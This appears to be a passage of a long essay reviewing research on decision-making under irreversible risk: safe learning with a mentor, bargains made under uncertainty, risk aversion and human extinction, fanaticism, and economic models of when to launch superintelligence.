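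Learning algorithms usually shrink their average loss by trying everything and making up for early mistakes later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why this fails when mistakes are permanent. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee anything better than a guess, and an agent that guesses wrong loses a full unit of reward on every later step, so its average loss never shrinks.

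Theorists therefore tend to assume that agents can recover. Some restart the agent periodically, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Reinforcement learning researchers call this property ergodicity, a third meaning of the word. A less obvious approach is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current state, so that an agent in Hell counts as a success because no action available there would earn more reward.

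Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this last standard is dangerous. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep exploring, in case it has missed something better. If no course of action offers nearly perfect rewards forever, then with probability 1 the agent will eventually be destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. Each experiment may be fairly safe, but the risk accumulates because the agent never stops experimenting, as with Taleb's repeated risks of ruin.

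### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent sees its situation and may ask the mentor to demonstrate what they would do. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, never observes its rewards and is never reset. It may never see exactly the same situation twice. The agent's regret is the reward the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the same starting point, minus the reward the agent earns. If the mentor would have reached Heaven and the agent is in Hell, this regret grows at every step.

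The central assumption is *local generalization*. Copying an action the mentor chose in a similar situation must be almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the new one, and the largest possible difference in safety must be proportional to the distance between the two situations. The agent must be able to measure that distance. It must also know a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. Either that class must be especially easy to learn, or new situations must not be too concentrated in a few unpredictable places.

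The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose an action. If the mentor has already demonstrated that action in a nearby situation, the agent takes it. If not, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, to improve the learning algorithm.

By the main theorem, both the regret and the number of questions over T steps grow no faster than about T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Because this power is below 1, the average regret per step and the rate of asking both fall toward zero, so in the long run the agent performs almost as well as the mentor and rarely needs help.

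An important step in the proof is to limit the extra chance of catastrophe over the whole period, not just the average per step. The agent does this by using a stricter test of familiarity when the period is longer. In one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the total extra risk over 100 million steps is about 1%. The agent can lose at most one unit of reward per step in a catastrophe, so the regret is about 1 million, or 1% of the maximum possible reward.

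The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. By the same rough estimate, an agent that takes a million steps asks for help about 3% of the time with one dimension and 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, it would need about 10²² steps to bring the rate down to 10%. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

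The theorem describes what happens as T grows, so it does not settle a choice made only once, where T is 1. The agent could ask about its only decision and copy the answer, which would give it zero regret but leave the whole problem to the mentor. If the mentor is the group, it is only 85% sure of its values. If the group is mistaken, an agent that copied it would still have zero regret, even though the future would be worthless. Earlier demonstrations would not help much either, because the mentor has never done anything similar to fixing a civilisation's values.

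In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent with no mentor. At each step it can abstain and receive a reward of 0, or commit and receive a reward that is at most 1 but could be disastrously negative. They assume that committing is beneficial in fully familiar situations and that its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If the agent commits only where it can rule out a catastrophe, its average regret falls toward zero. But they prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very far from anything familiar. The agent then cannot safely find out whether committing is good, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should always abstain.

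That conclusion depends on their assumption that gains are limited but losses are unlimited. If committing is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1,000, maximizing expected value also means abstaining. In the value example, both gains and losses are limited, so the familiar disagreement about risk applies again.

### Agreements that depend on not knowing

The compromise could also come from a bargain between two groups with different values. The value of waiting usually favours delaying such decisions until people know more, but Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good bargains are possible only while people are uncertain. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract signed before lightning strikes the house, but not from one signed afterward.

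In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each. If each country's utility is the logarithm (base 10) of its resources, the race has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as having 100 units for certain, which is a fiftieth of what each would get under the agreement.

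The size of this benefit depends on the utility curve. With square-root utility, the race is worth as much as a guaranteed 2,550 units, so sharing is still much better. For a risk-neutral country, the race is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an equal share. With logarithmic utility, the race would be worth only 10 units if the loser kept 0.01 units instead of 1.

At even odds, each country needs more than 100 units to prefer an agreement, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 of the 10,000 to bargain over. If one country has a 90% chance of winning, it needs about 3,981 and the other needs 2.5, so the surplus falls to 6,016. At 99%, the surplus is 879. Suppose the odds are even today, but next year both countries will learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. Waiting until then reduces the surplus by 3,784 units, whichever country is favored. Forethought shows that, with this utility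 function, the expected surplus never rises as the two sides learn who is likely to win, whatever the starting odds.

This seems to conflict with the rule that free information cannot hurt someone deciding alone, but two parties can share a risk only while both still face it. Forethought's proof, however, counts only news about who will win. If the countries might also learn that they were bargaining over the wrong things, waiting has a value that the proof leaves out.

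An agreement does not increase total resources, so an outsider who valued every unit equally would gain nothing from the sharing itself. Forethought gives the outsider other reasons to favour sharing. A single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone with no way to leave, while two independent systems would let people compare them and trade. Someone unsure whether A or B is correct has a similar reason to prefer a divided future.

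Forethought also considers bargains about moral questions. Ava and Ben each expect to have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory will turn out to be true, in which case each unit can do 100 times as much good. Ava cares only about doing good, while Ben values a unit equally either way. They agree that Ben will give Ava his 50 units if the theory is true and that she will give him 6 of hers if it is false. Ben's expected utility rises from 50 to 50.4 and Ava's from 545 to about 1,040. The factor of 100 is another comparison between the scales of two moral theories, so Ava's gain is only as reliable as that comparison.

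The agreement would be hard to enforce. Once one country is confident of winning, it has a strong reason to break the agreement, and sanctions or damage to its reputation will hardly matter. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same rate and punish small violations, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms. But either side might develop the decisive technology in secret. An enforcer that neither side can influence would also resemble the AGI in Forethought's earlier account of lock-in, and could make even a bad agreement permanent.

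Forethought's main worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. They might later discover that their reasoning was poor from the start, which is different from losing a fair bet, where both sides accept that they could lose. For example, when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

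Forethought proposes several safeguards, such as testing whether people understand what they are giving up, and letting a future AI model that both sides trust cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when they were made. Agreements could also expire, although each side might then race to become stronger before renegotiating. Forethought leans toward gradually permitting the safest kinds of agreement, and thinks those between great powers have the most promise but would be the hardest to achieve. Another safeguard would cap the share of their future resources that people could commit, perhaps at 10%. Unlike the all-or-nothing lock-in, an agreement with that cap would let people decide later what to do with the other 90%.

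## 2022 to 2026: risk aversion applied to human extinction

The cautious choosers described so far mostly treated extinction, or a future worth no more than extinction, as the worst possible outcome. But people could also survive for a billion years in misery, and a chooser who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might care more about preventing that than about preventing extinction.

### Pettigrew's four futures

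The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses this idea to challenge longtermism in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). He does not advise anyone to bring about extinction. He says he does not know what to conclude overall, and he hopes readers will think harder about risk without changing where they donate.

In Pettigrew's model, a donor can do nothing, give to a fund that lowers the probability of extinction in the coming century by 1 in 100,000, or give to an imaginary charity that works for a painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life.

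| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy (10 billion people for a billion years) | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The fund makes extinction less likely and raises the probability of each of the other three futures in proportion to how likely it already is. The chance of the happy future therefore rises by about 1 in 10 billion, and the chance of the miserable one by about 1 in a trillion. In expectation, the fund adds about a billion happy years and the charity removes about a billion, so a risk-neutral donor should give to the fund.

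Now suppose the donor uses Buchak's rule with the risk function p¹·⁵. The rule weights a small change in probability by the slope of this function, which is 1.5√p. For the miserable future, p is the probability of getting something better, which is almost 1, so the slope is about 1.5. For the happy future, p is 1 in 100,000, so the slope is about 0.005. The fund now loses about 15 million points by making misery more likely. It gains just under 5 million from the happy future and 1.5 million from the mediocre one, for a net loss of about 9 million. The charity gains about 9 million, so it ranks first, doing nothing ranks second and the fund ranks last.

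The ranking flips when the exponent passes about 1.41. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but at an exponent of about 1.4 the rule gives a change in the happy future's probability only a hundredth of the weight it gives an equal change in the miserable future's. The mediocre future raises the threshold slightly. An exponent of 1.41 is not extreme caution, since a person with that exponent values a 50% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, at about 38. In the lock-in example, someone with this kind of risk function prefers the slow path once the exponent passes 1.37, so almost anyone cautious enough to refuse the lock-in would also rank Pettigrew's charity first.

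An expected-utility maximizer would also give this ranking if their utility function made the miserable future slightly more than 100 times as bad as the happy one is good.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the probability of extinction. It would also hold if art, science and other achievements made the happy future twice as valuable. But it depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future. At 1 in 100 million, the exponent would have to be about 1.94 for the result to hold. At 1 in a billion, the good in the mediocre future would outweigh the danger of misery for any remotely plausible exponent. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these probabilities.

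### Whose caution counts

This argument applies only to donors who are cautious. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by adapting Buchak's principle that when making a choice for other people, we should defer to their attitudes to risk, or use the most cautious reasonable attitude if we don't know theirs. Mogensen reports Buchak's example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave some pain in both cases. Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

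We do not know how future people will feel about risk, so Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. In Buchak's example, a person near the limit of reasonable risk aversion cares five times as much about the worse half of possible results as about the better half. With a risk function of the form used above, this means an exponent of about 2.6, so the group should lock in only if its probability of success is above about 92%.

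Pettigrew finds this too strict, because a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk should not settle the matter. He would average the risk functions of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the more cautious ones, but only when someone might be harmed. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent, with no time to consult the others. The leader knows that five would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. Since most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, he argues that even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose as a cautious one would.

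Mogensen objects that averaging people's risk attitudes can fail to respect those attitudes. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function p². Each can have a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. The toss scores 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 for each, so both would refuse it. But their total welfare is certain to be 11 with the toss and 10 without it, so a planner who applies their shared risk function to the total will toss the coin.

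To respect each person's attitude to risk, the planner would have to score each person's prospects separately and then combine the scores. This works if the same people exist whatever happens. But decisions about extinction also determine who will exist, and a person who is never born has no level of welfare to score. The planner could count only people who are certain to exist, but that leaves out nearly everyone in the long-run future. The planner could instead assign a welfare of 0 to people who never exist, but Mogensen finds it incredible that they would have any level of welfare.

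Another possibility is to score each possible population by its members' own prospects, then apply the risk function again across populations. Mogensen tests this with an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, which has three equally likely states of the world.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | never exists, or 1 |

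If Csaba never exists in state 3, each state has a different population. Total welfare is 4, 10 and 10, and the score is 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. If Csaba exists in state 3 with a welfare of 1, states 2 and 3 have the same population. The rule must then treat each person as facing a gamble between those two states, which is worth 2.5 to Afryea, 2.5 to Beom-seok and 0.25 to Csaba, or 5.25 in total. The score falls to 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or about 4.56. Adding a life worth living, with no effect on anyone else, therefore makes the option worse under this rule. Mogensen knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies.

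Pettigrew answered in 2023 that a planner has to justify only the risk function to the people affected, not the final choice, because morality may already settle how good each outcome is. Mogensen replies that people could still reasonably complain when a planner overrides a preference they all share. A duty to justify one's risk function to others must also rest on something besides producing good outcomes, but the longtermists Pettigrew is challenging mostly argue from good outcomes alone.

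Mogensen's reply is a convincing objection to the claim that everyone must choose cautiously on behalf of future people. It does not affect the first argument, because a cautious donor who uses their own risk function doesn't have to combine different people's attitudes to risk. In the lock-in example, different people would probably be born on each path, so the group could consult those alive now but not most of those whose lives depend on the choice.

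### The reply in *The Monist*

The philosophy journal *The Monist* published Pettigrew's paper in 2024 alongside a reply by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They think a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent is a more natural explanation than Pettigrew's for the intuition that the leader should turn back. Such a duty would also explain why many people think a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor does not know how cautious the patient is. They do not claim that the duty exists, only that it explains these intuitions better than giving extra weight to cautious attitudes does.

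They also describe a parent who can have a child now or later. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude to risk would favour having waited, while the second child's would favour having taken the gamble. Whatever the parent does will therefore be wrong under a rule that defers to the risk attitudes of the people affected.

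Their most practical objection is that a cautious donor would prevent misery better by working against permanent totalitarianism, for example, than by causing extinction. In Pettigrew's model, the charity lowers the chance of the miserable future by about 1 in a trillion. A project that shifted the same amount of probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one would score about 15 million points under p¹·⁵, compared with the charity's 9 million. Pettigrew's model does not include such a project, though it is at least as realistic as a charity that could end humanity painlessly. Real attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve violence, and could make a miserable future more likely.

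Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a further problem in the rule itself. In their example, civilisations on two planets, ours and another, will both become utopias worth 100 each with probability 0.7, or dystopias worth −100 each with probability 0.3. Under p², a single planet's gamble scores −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, slightly below extinction's 0. If humanity ended itself now, the other planet's gamble would still go ahead, scoring −2. If humanity waited before ending itself, it would have an even chance of first gaining the ability to prevent the other civilisation from arising. Waiting therefore offers a 50% chance of replacing the −2 gamble with a certain 0, yet it scores −100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5. Expected utility cannot produce this result, because the independence axiom ensures that a chance of swapping an option for a better one never makes the overall prospect worse.

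### Tiny chances of vast futures

Risk neutrality has the opposite problem. Pettigrew's fund gets nearly all its expected value from a 1 in 10 billion increase in the chance of a long happy future. He compares the fund with saving 100 children, which would add about 7,000 years of life. At that rate, a risk-neutral donor should prefer the fund even to saving 14 million children.

If value has no upper limit, this kind of reasoning leads to *fanaticism*. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defines this as the view that any sure good is worse than even a tiny chance of some large enough finite good. A fanatical group would give up the slow path's certain 80 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a good enough future, even if humanity would otherwise go extinct.

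Fanaticism is hard to reject outright. Suppose a person will always accept a 1% relative cut in their chance of winning, such as from 50% to 49.5%, if the prize grows enough. After 3,000 such trades, their chance is less than one in ten trillion. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a 1% cut no matter how large the prize becomes. Kowalczyk defends a form of fanaticism limited to rescue cases, but suggests that people may often be right to hesitate in practice even if fanaticism is true.

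But a fanatic can also do badly by their own standards. Suppose the St Petersburg game, which has infinite expected value, pays out in units of value. A risk-neutral player's winnings are always finite, so they will trade them for another play with every prize reduced by 1. They therefore always end up with the reduced game, when they could have had the original by keeping their winnings.

### A ceiling on utility or a cutoff for probability

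A *bounded* utility function, which Savage's postulates require, prevents these trades. One example is u(v) = v/(v + c), which approaches 1 as v grows. With this function, the expected utility of a gamble that pays nothing unless it wins cannot exceed its probability of winning. If c is 100, a future worth 80 has a utility of about 0.44, so the group would never exchange it for such a gamble with less than a 44% chance of winning, however large the prize.

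If c is a million, the curve is almost straight between 0 and 100, so the group locks in as a risk-neutral group would. But it still won't give up the certain 80 for any chance smaller than about 1 in 12,500. So a chooser can reject long shots without being cautious about the lock-in.

The drawback appears near the upper limit of utility, where further improvements add almost nothing to it. With c at 100, a civilisation whose future is already worth 10,000 would refuse a 0.5% risk of extinction even to double that value. If utility has a matching lower limit, the same civilisation becomes reckless when its prospects are bad enough. Facing a certain −10,000, it would accept a 99% chance of −20,000 for a 1% chance of 0.

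Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. If the cutoff is one in a million, Pettigrew's miserable future no longer counts but the happy one does, so even the most cautious donor should give to the fund. With a cutoff of one in 100 million, both futures count and his argument works again.

A cutoff also makes the choice depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. The long happy future covers an enormous number of possible histories, each far less likely than one in a million, so a cutoff would exclude all of them if the description were detailed enough to list them separately. A person who ignores a one-in-two-million risk of destroying the world would also take that risk for a penny.

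Donors who ignore small changes in probability can also make the same mistake as regulators who ignore each chemical's small risk. If every donor ignored changes below 1 in 10,000, none would have a reason to give to Pettigrew's fund, even though a thousand equally effective donations could together remove the whole 1% risk of extinction.

### A future without an expected value

Without a ceiling on utility, the expected value of the future may not exist. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) uses the Pasadena game to explain how this can happen. In the game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69. But if the same terms are reordered so that two losses follow each gain, they add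 up to about 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson argues that the real future may have the same defect. In his model, civilisation spreads through space in clusters, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each cluster may die out or found another, and life in the clusters may be good or bad on average. If founding and dying out are equally likely, quadrupling a given size only about halves the chance that the future reaches it. Larger and larger futures then contribute more and more to the expected value, so the contributions of the good ones add up to plus infinity and those of the bad ones to minus infinity.

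If there is any chance that this model is correct, no option has an expected value. Someone choosing between two breakfast cereals could not say that either is better for the world, or even that they are equally good. The problem disappears if the matter and energy within reach are finite, because total value then has a limit. Wilkinson replies that nobody knows endless growth to be impossible, so the problem remains if even a tiny probability of it counts.

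The long-run justification for maximizing expected utility fails here even if the choice could be repeated forever, because the average result would never converge. Bounded utility would give every option a defined expected utility, and Wilkinson acknowledges that this would be a new argument for departing from risk neutrality if there were no other solution.

Wilkinson thinks there is such a rule. It arranges an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off the same small probability at each end, and averages the rest. As the cuts shrink toward zero, this average may approach a limit, which Wilkinson calls the option's *invariant value*. If the good and bad futures mirror each other exactly, they cancel at every step and the limit is 0. When an option has an ordinary expected value, its invariant value is the same. To compare options that have no such limit, the rule first subtracts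 one option from the other at each point in the ordering, such as median from median. Saving a life now adds the same amount at every point, so the rule ranks it above doing nothing.

Cutting twice as much from one end as from the other could give a different answer. Wilkinson defends equal cuts by arguing that only they set the value of every symmetric gamble at its midpoint. His rule also violates the independence axiom, which is a problem because much of the case for applying expected utility to a single choice rests on that axiom. He replies that, for gambles like these, any rule that satisfies independence must violate some other very plausible principle. He also accepts that the real future may be too complicated even for his rule, in which case the argument for risk sensitivity would apply again.

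The repaired theory is still fanatical. If good futures are more likely than equally large bad ones, it ranks even the smallest increase in humanity's chance of long-term survival above any finite benefit to people alive now. If bad futures are more likely, it ranks a lower chance of survival above a higher one, so even someone with no aversion to risk would agree with Pettigrew's cautious donor.

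## 2023 to 2026: models of whether and when to launch superintelligence

Since 2023, several economists and philosophers have built expected-utility models of whether and when to launch *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. This choice is much like the lock-in. They mostly take expected-utility maximization for granted and argue about its inputs. Depending on the assumptions, the largest extinction risk worth taking ranges from less than 1% to more than 95%.

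### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces an extinction risk of δ per year. Society decides how many years, T, to run it. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and each person then consumes c = c₀e^(gT) every year, where c₀ is consumption today. Extinction has a utility of 0, so society should choose T to maximize

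e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of running the AI puts a utility of u(c) at risk with probability δ, which costs about δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by gc, which adds gc × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar. The extra year is therefore worth it as long as

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) ≤ g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 for the United States today, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by the usual estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the right side is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

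How long that takes depends on how sharply the utility function curves. Jones measures this curvature on the same scale as the Copenhagen experimenters, where a risk aversion of 0 means a straight line and 1 means the logarithm. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀), which reaches 10 only when consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. In Jones's model, society should then run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction.

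With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − c₀/c, and the value of a year of life reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%.

The sharp fall occurs because utility has a ceiling when risk aversion is 2. Utility is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would raise each year's utility by only a sixth. People whose consumption would otherwise stay the same should therefore accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so large enough gains in consumption can justify almost any risk.

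The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the condition falls to 5, which is less than 6, so society should never turn the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

People at different incomes would also disagree. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would want to turn on even the AI with the 2% risk.

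### Longer lives instead of higher incomes

Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes unlimited, and the AI may also halve the death rate. The table shows the largest extinction risk a planner should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
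|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

A planner with a risk aversion of 2 would not accept the lock-in's 15% risk in exchange for any amount of wealth, but would accept it if success also halved the death rate.

Longer lives make such a difference because Jones's utility function gives diminishing returns to consumption within a year but adds up utility across years. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units". Halving the death rate increases discounted life-years by a third, so a 25% risk of losing everything would exactly cancel the gain. Higher consumption raises the acceptable risk a little further.

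Part of that gain is extra people, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. This matters most when the planner discounts the future very little. With a risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, if the death rate stays the same, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% because a longer future is at stake. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk instead rises to 91%.

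That last figure depends on slightly faster population growth compounding over many centuries. In another of Jones's examples, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who does not discount the future should still accept a risk of up to 50%.

The same willingness to pay for longer lives justifies spending heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. In most of his scenarios, society should spend at least 1% of its output each year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it gives no weight to future generations. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) would in some cases give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small extinction risks.

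### Letting society pause

In Jones's first model, consumption grows only while the AI is running, and society cannot make the AI safer before turning it on. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, changes both assumptions. If consumption grows by 2% a year without the AI, a planner with almost logarithmic utility should run the AI for 15 years instead of 37. Some planners who are more cautious, and who should run the AI in Jones's model, should now never run it.

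Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause helps only if the planner's utility curves gently and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3.3%. When it does harm, it lowers that value by around 0.4%, mostly because the gains from growth arrive later.

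If the planner can choose how long to pause, the best pause may be long. If the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, a 13-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.27%. Houlden originally found that few planners should pause. In August 2025 he reported that his code had sometimes settled on a pause that was better than nearby lengths but not the best overall. The corrected code finds more cases in which some pause is best, so the original results understated the case for waiting.

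### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive now and asks when launching superintelligence would give them the longest and best lives.

Its simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die each year, and at that rate a person would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

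(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% limit depends on success adding more than a thousand years to people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The model also treats each extra year as equally valuable. If a person's utility were instead the square root of the years they have left, the limit would be about 83%.

### When to launch

Launching now and never launching are not the only choices, since safety research might lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model balances two effects of waiting. Each year about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit, and safety work removes some fraction of the remaining risk. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch and r the rate at which the risk falls. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

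(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, this formula gives a launch after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. Life expectancy is then about 774 years. The table shows the results of Bostrom's formulas as he adds assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Years until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
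| Safety progress only | 8.8 | 32% |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 15.3 | 23% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 | 37% |
| Utility curves over total life | about 9 | 31% |

Discounting makes people more willing to wait here because most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they count for little, while dying soon is still nearly as bad. If life after launch is better, people are more eager to reach it.

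In the first model, the best waiting time is longest when safety progress is moderately fast, quick enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to make the risk small soon. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it so little that people should launch at once and accept the full 50%. At 10% a year, they should wait about 9.4 years, until the risk is 19%. At 50% a year, they should wait only 3.9 years, by which time the risk is about 3%.

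Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results, but the utility functions he tests are only mildly risk-averse. The last row of the table raises total life to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies of how people value their own health. A person with this utility function would accept a 40% risk of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining life. Even under Bostrom's most cautious setting, a person would accept a 36% risk. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would take such a gamble at even odds, and many would surely refuse it at 36% too.

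In a more detailed model, safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, then slows as they solve the easier problems. The best plan is often to finish the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Tests can make the pause more useful. In one version, people start out thinking that seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, while a failure raises it to about 64%. As the earlier work on the value of waiting would suggest, people should therefore choose a policy that responds to the results instead of a fixed launch date.

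The best date also differs from person to person. By the first model's formula, if the risk is 50%, someone with 10 years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 15 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret projects or become a permanent ban, and says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

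### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette, because a patient who declines surgery may die of the disease, while refusing to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually if nothing changes.

For someone who cares only about the length and quality of their own life, surgery is the better comparison if no safer treatment is on the way. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough made without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer. If people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years, for example, they might sensibly wait 50 years. Critics on the forums where Bostrom posted the paper objected that he treats such a breakthrough as a special case without estimating its likelihood. That likelihood matters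 a great deal because his case for an early launch rests mainly on the deaths that would occur while people waited.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but some people's refusal to swallow one of a billion pills suggests that at least some would agree with him.

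The comparison with surgery is weakest on the consequences of failure. A failed operation kills one patient, whose children live on, while a failed launch would kill people alive today and prevent all later generations from existing. Häggström objects that the models leave out these future people and the wishes of living people who care about them. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but thinks it may roughly cancel out, since the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. That reply covers only living relatives and leaves out a person's wish for humanity to continue.

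Bostrom told his forum critics that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view. He considers it one part of a plausible view and worth working out separately, as he had done in earlier papers with the view that counts all future generations. He added that governments and voters give little weight to people in the distant future. Häggström anticipated this kind of answer and rejected it, arguing that Bostrom is responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to leave for later. Studying one moral view at a time is reasonable, but the paper's abstract and conclusion present the surgery comparison as a general description of superintelligence, and it is accurate only if we count existing people alone.

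Even a little concern for future generations changes the result. One critic considered people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the first timing model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they could wait about 22 years instead of 9, which would lower the risk at launch from 32% to about 16%.

### Scattered deaths and everyone's death

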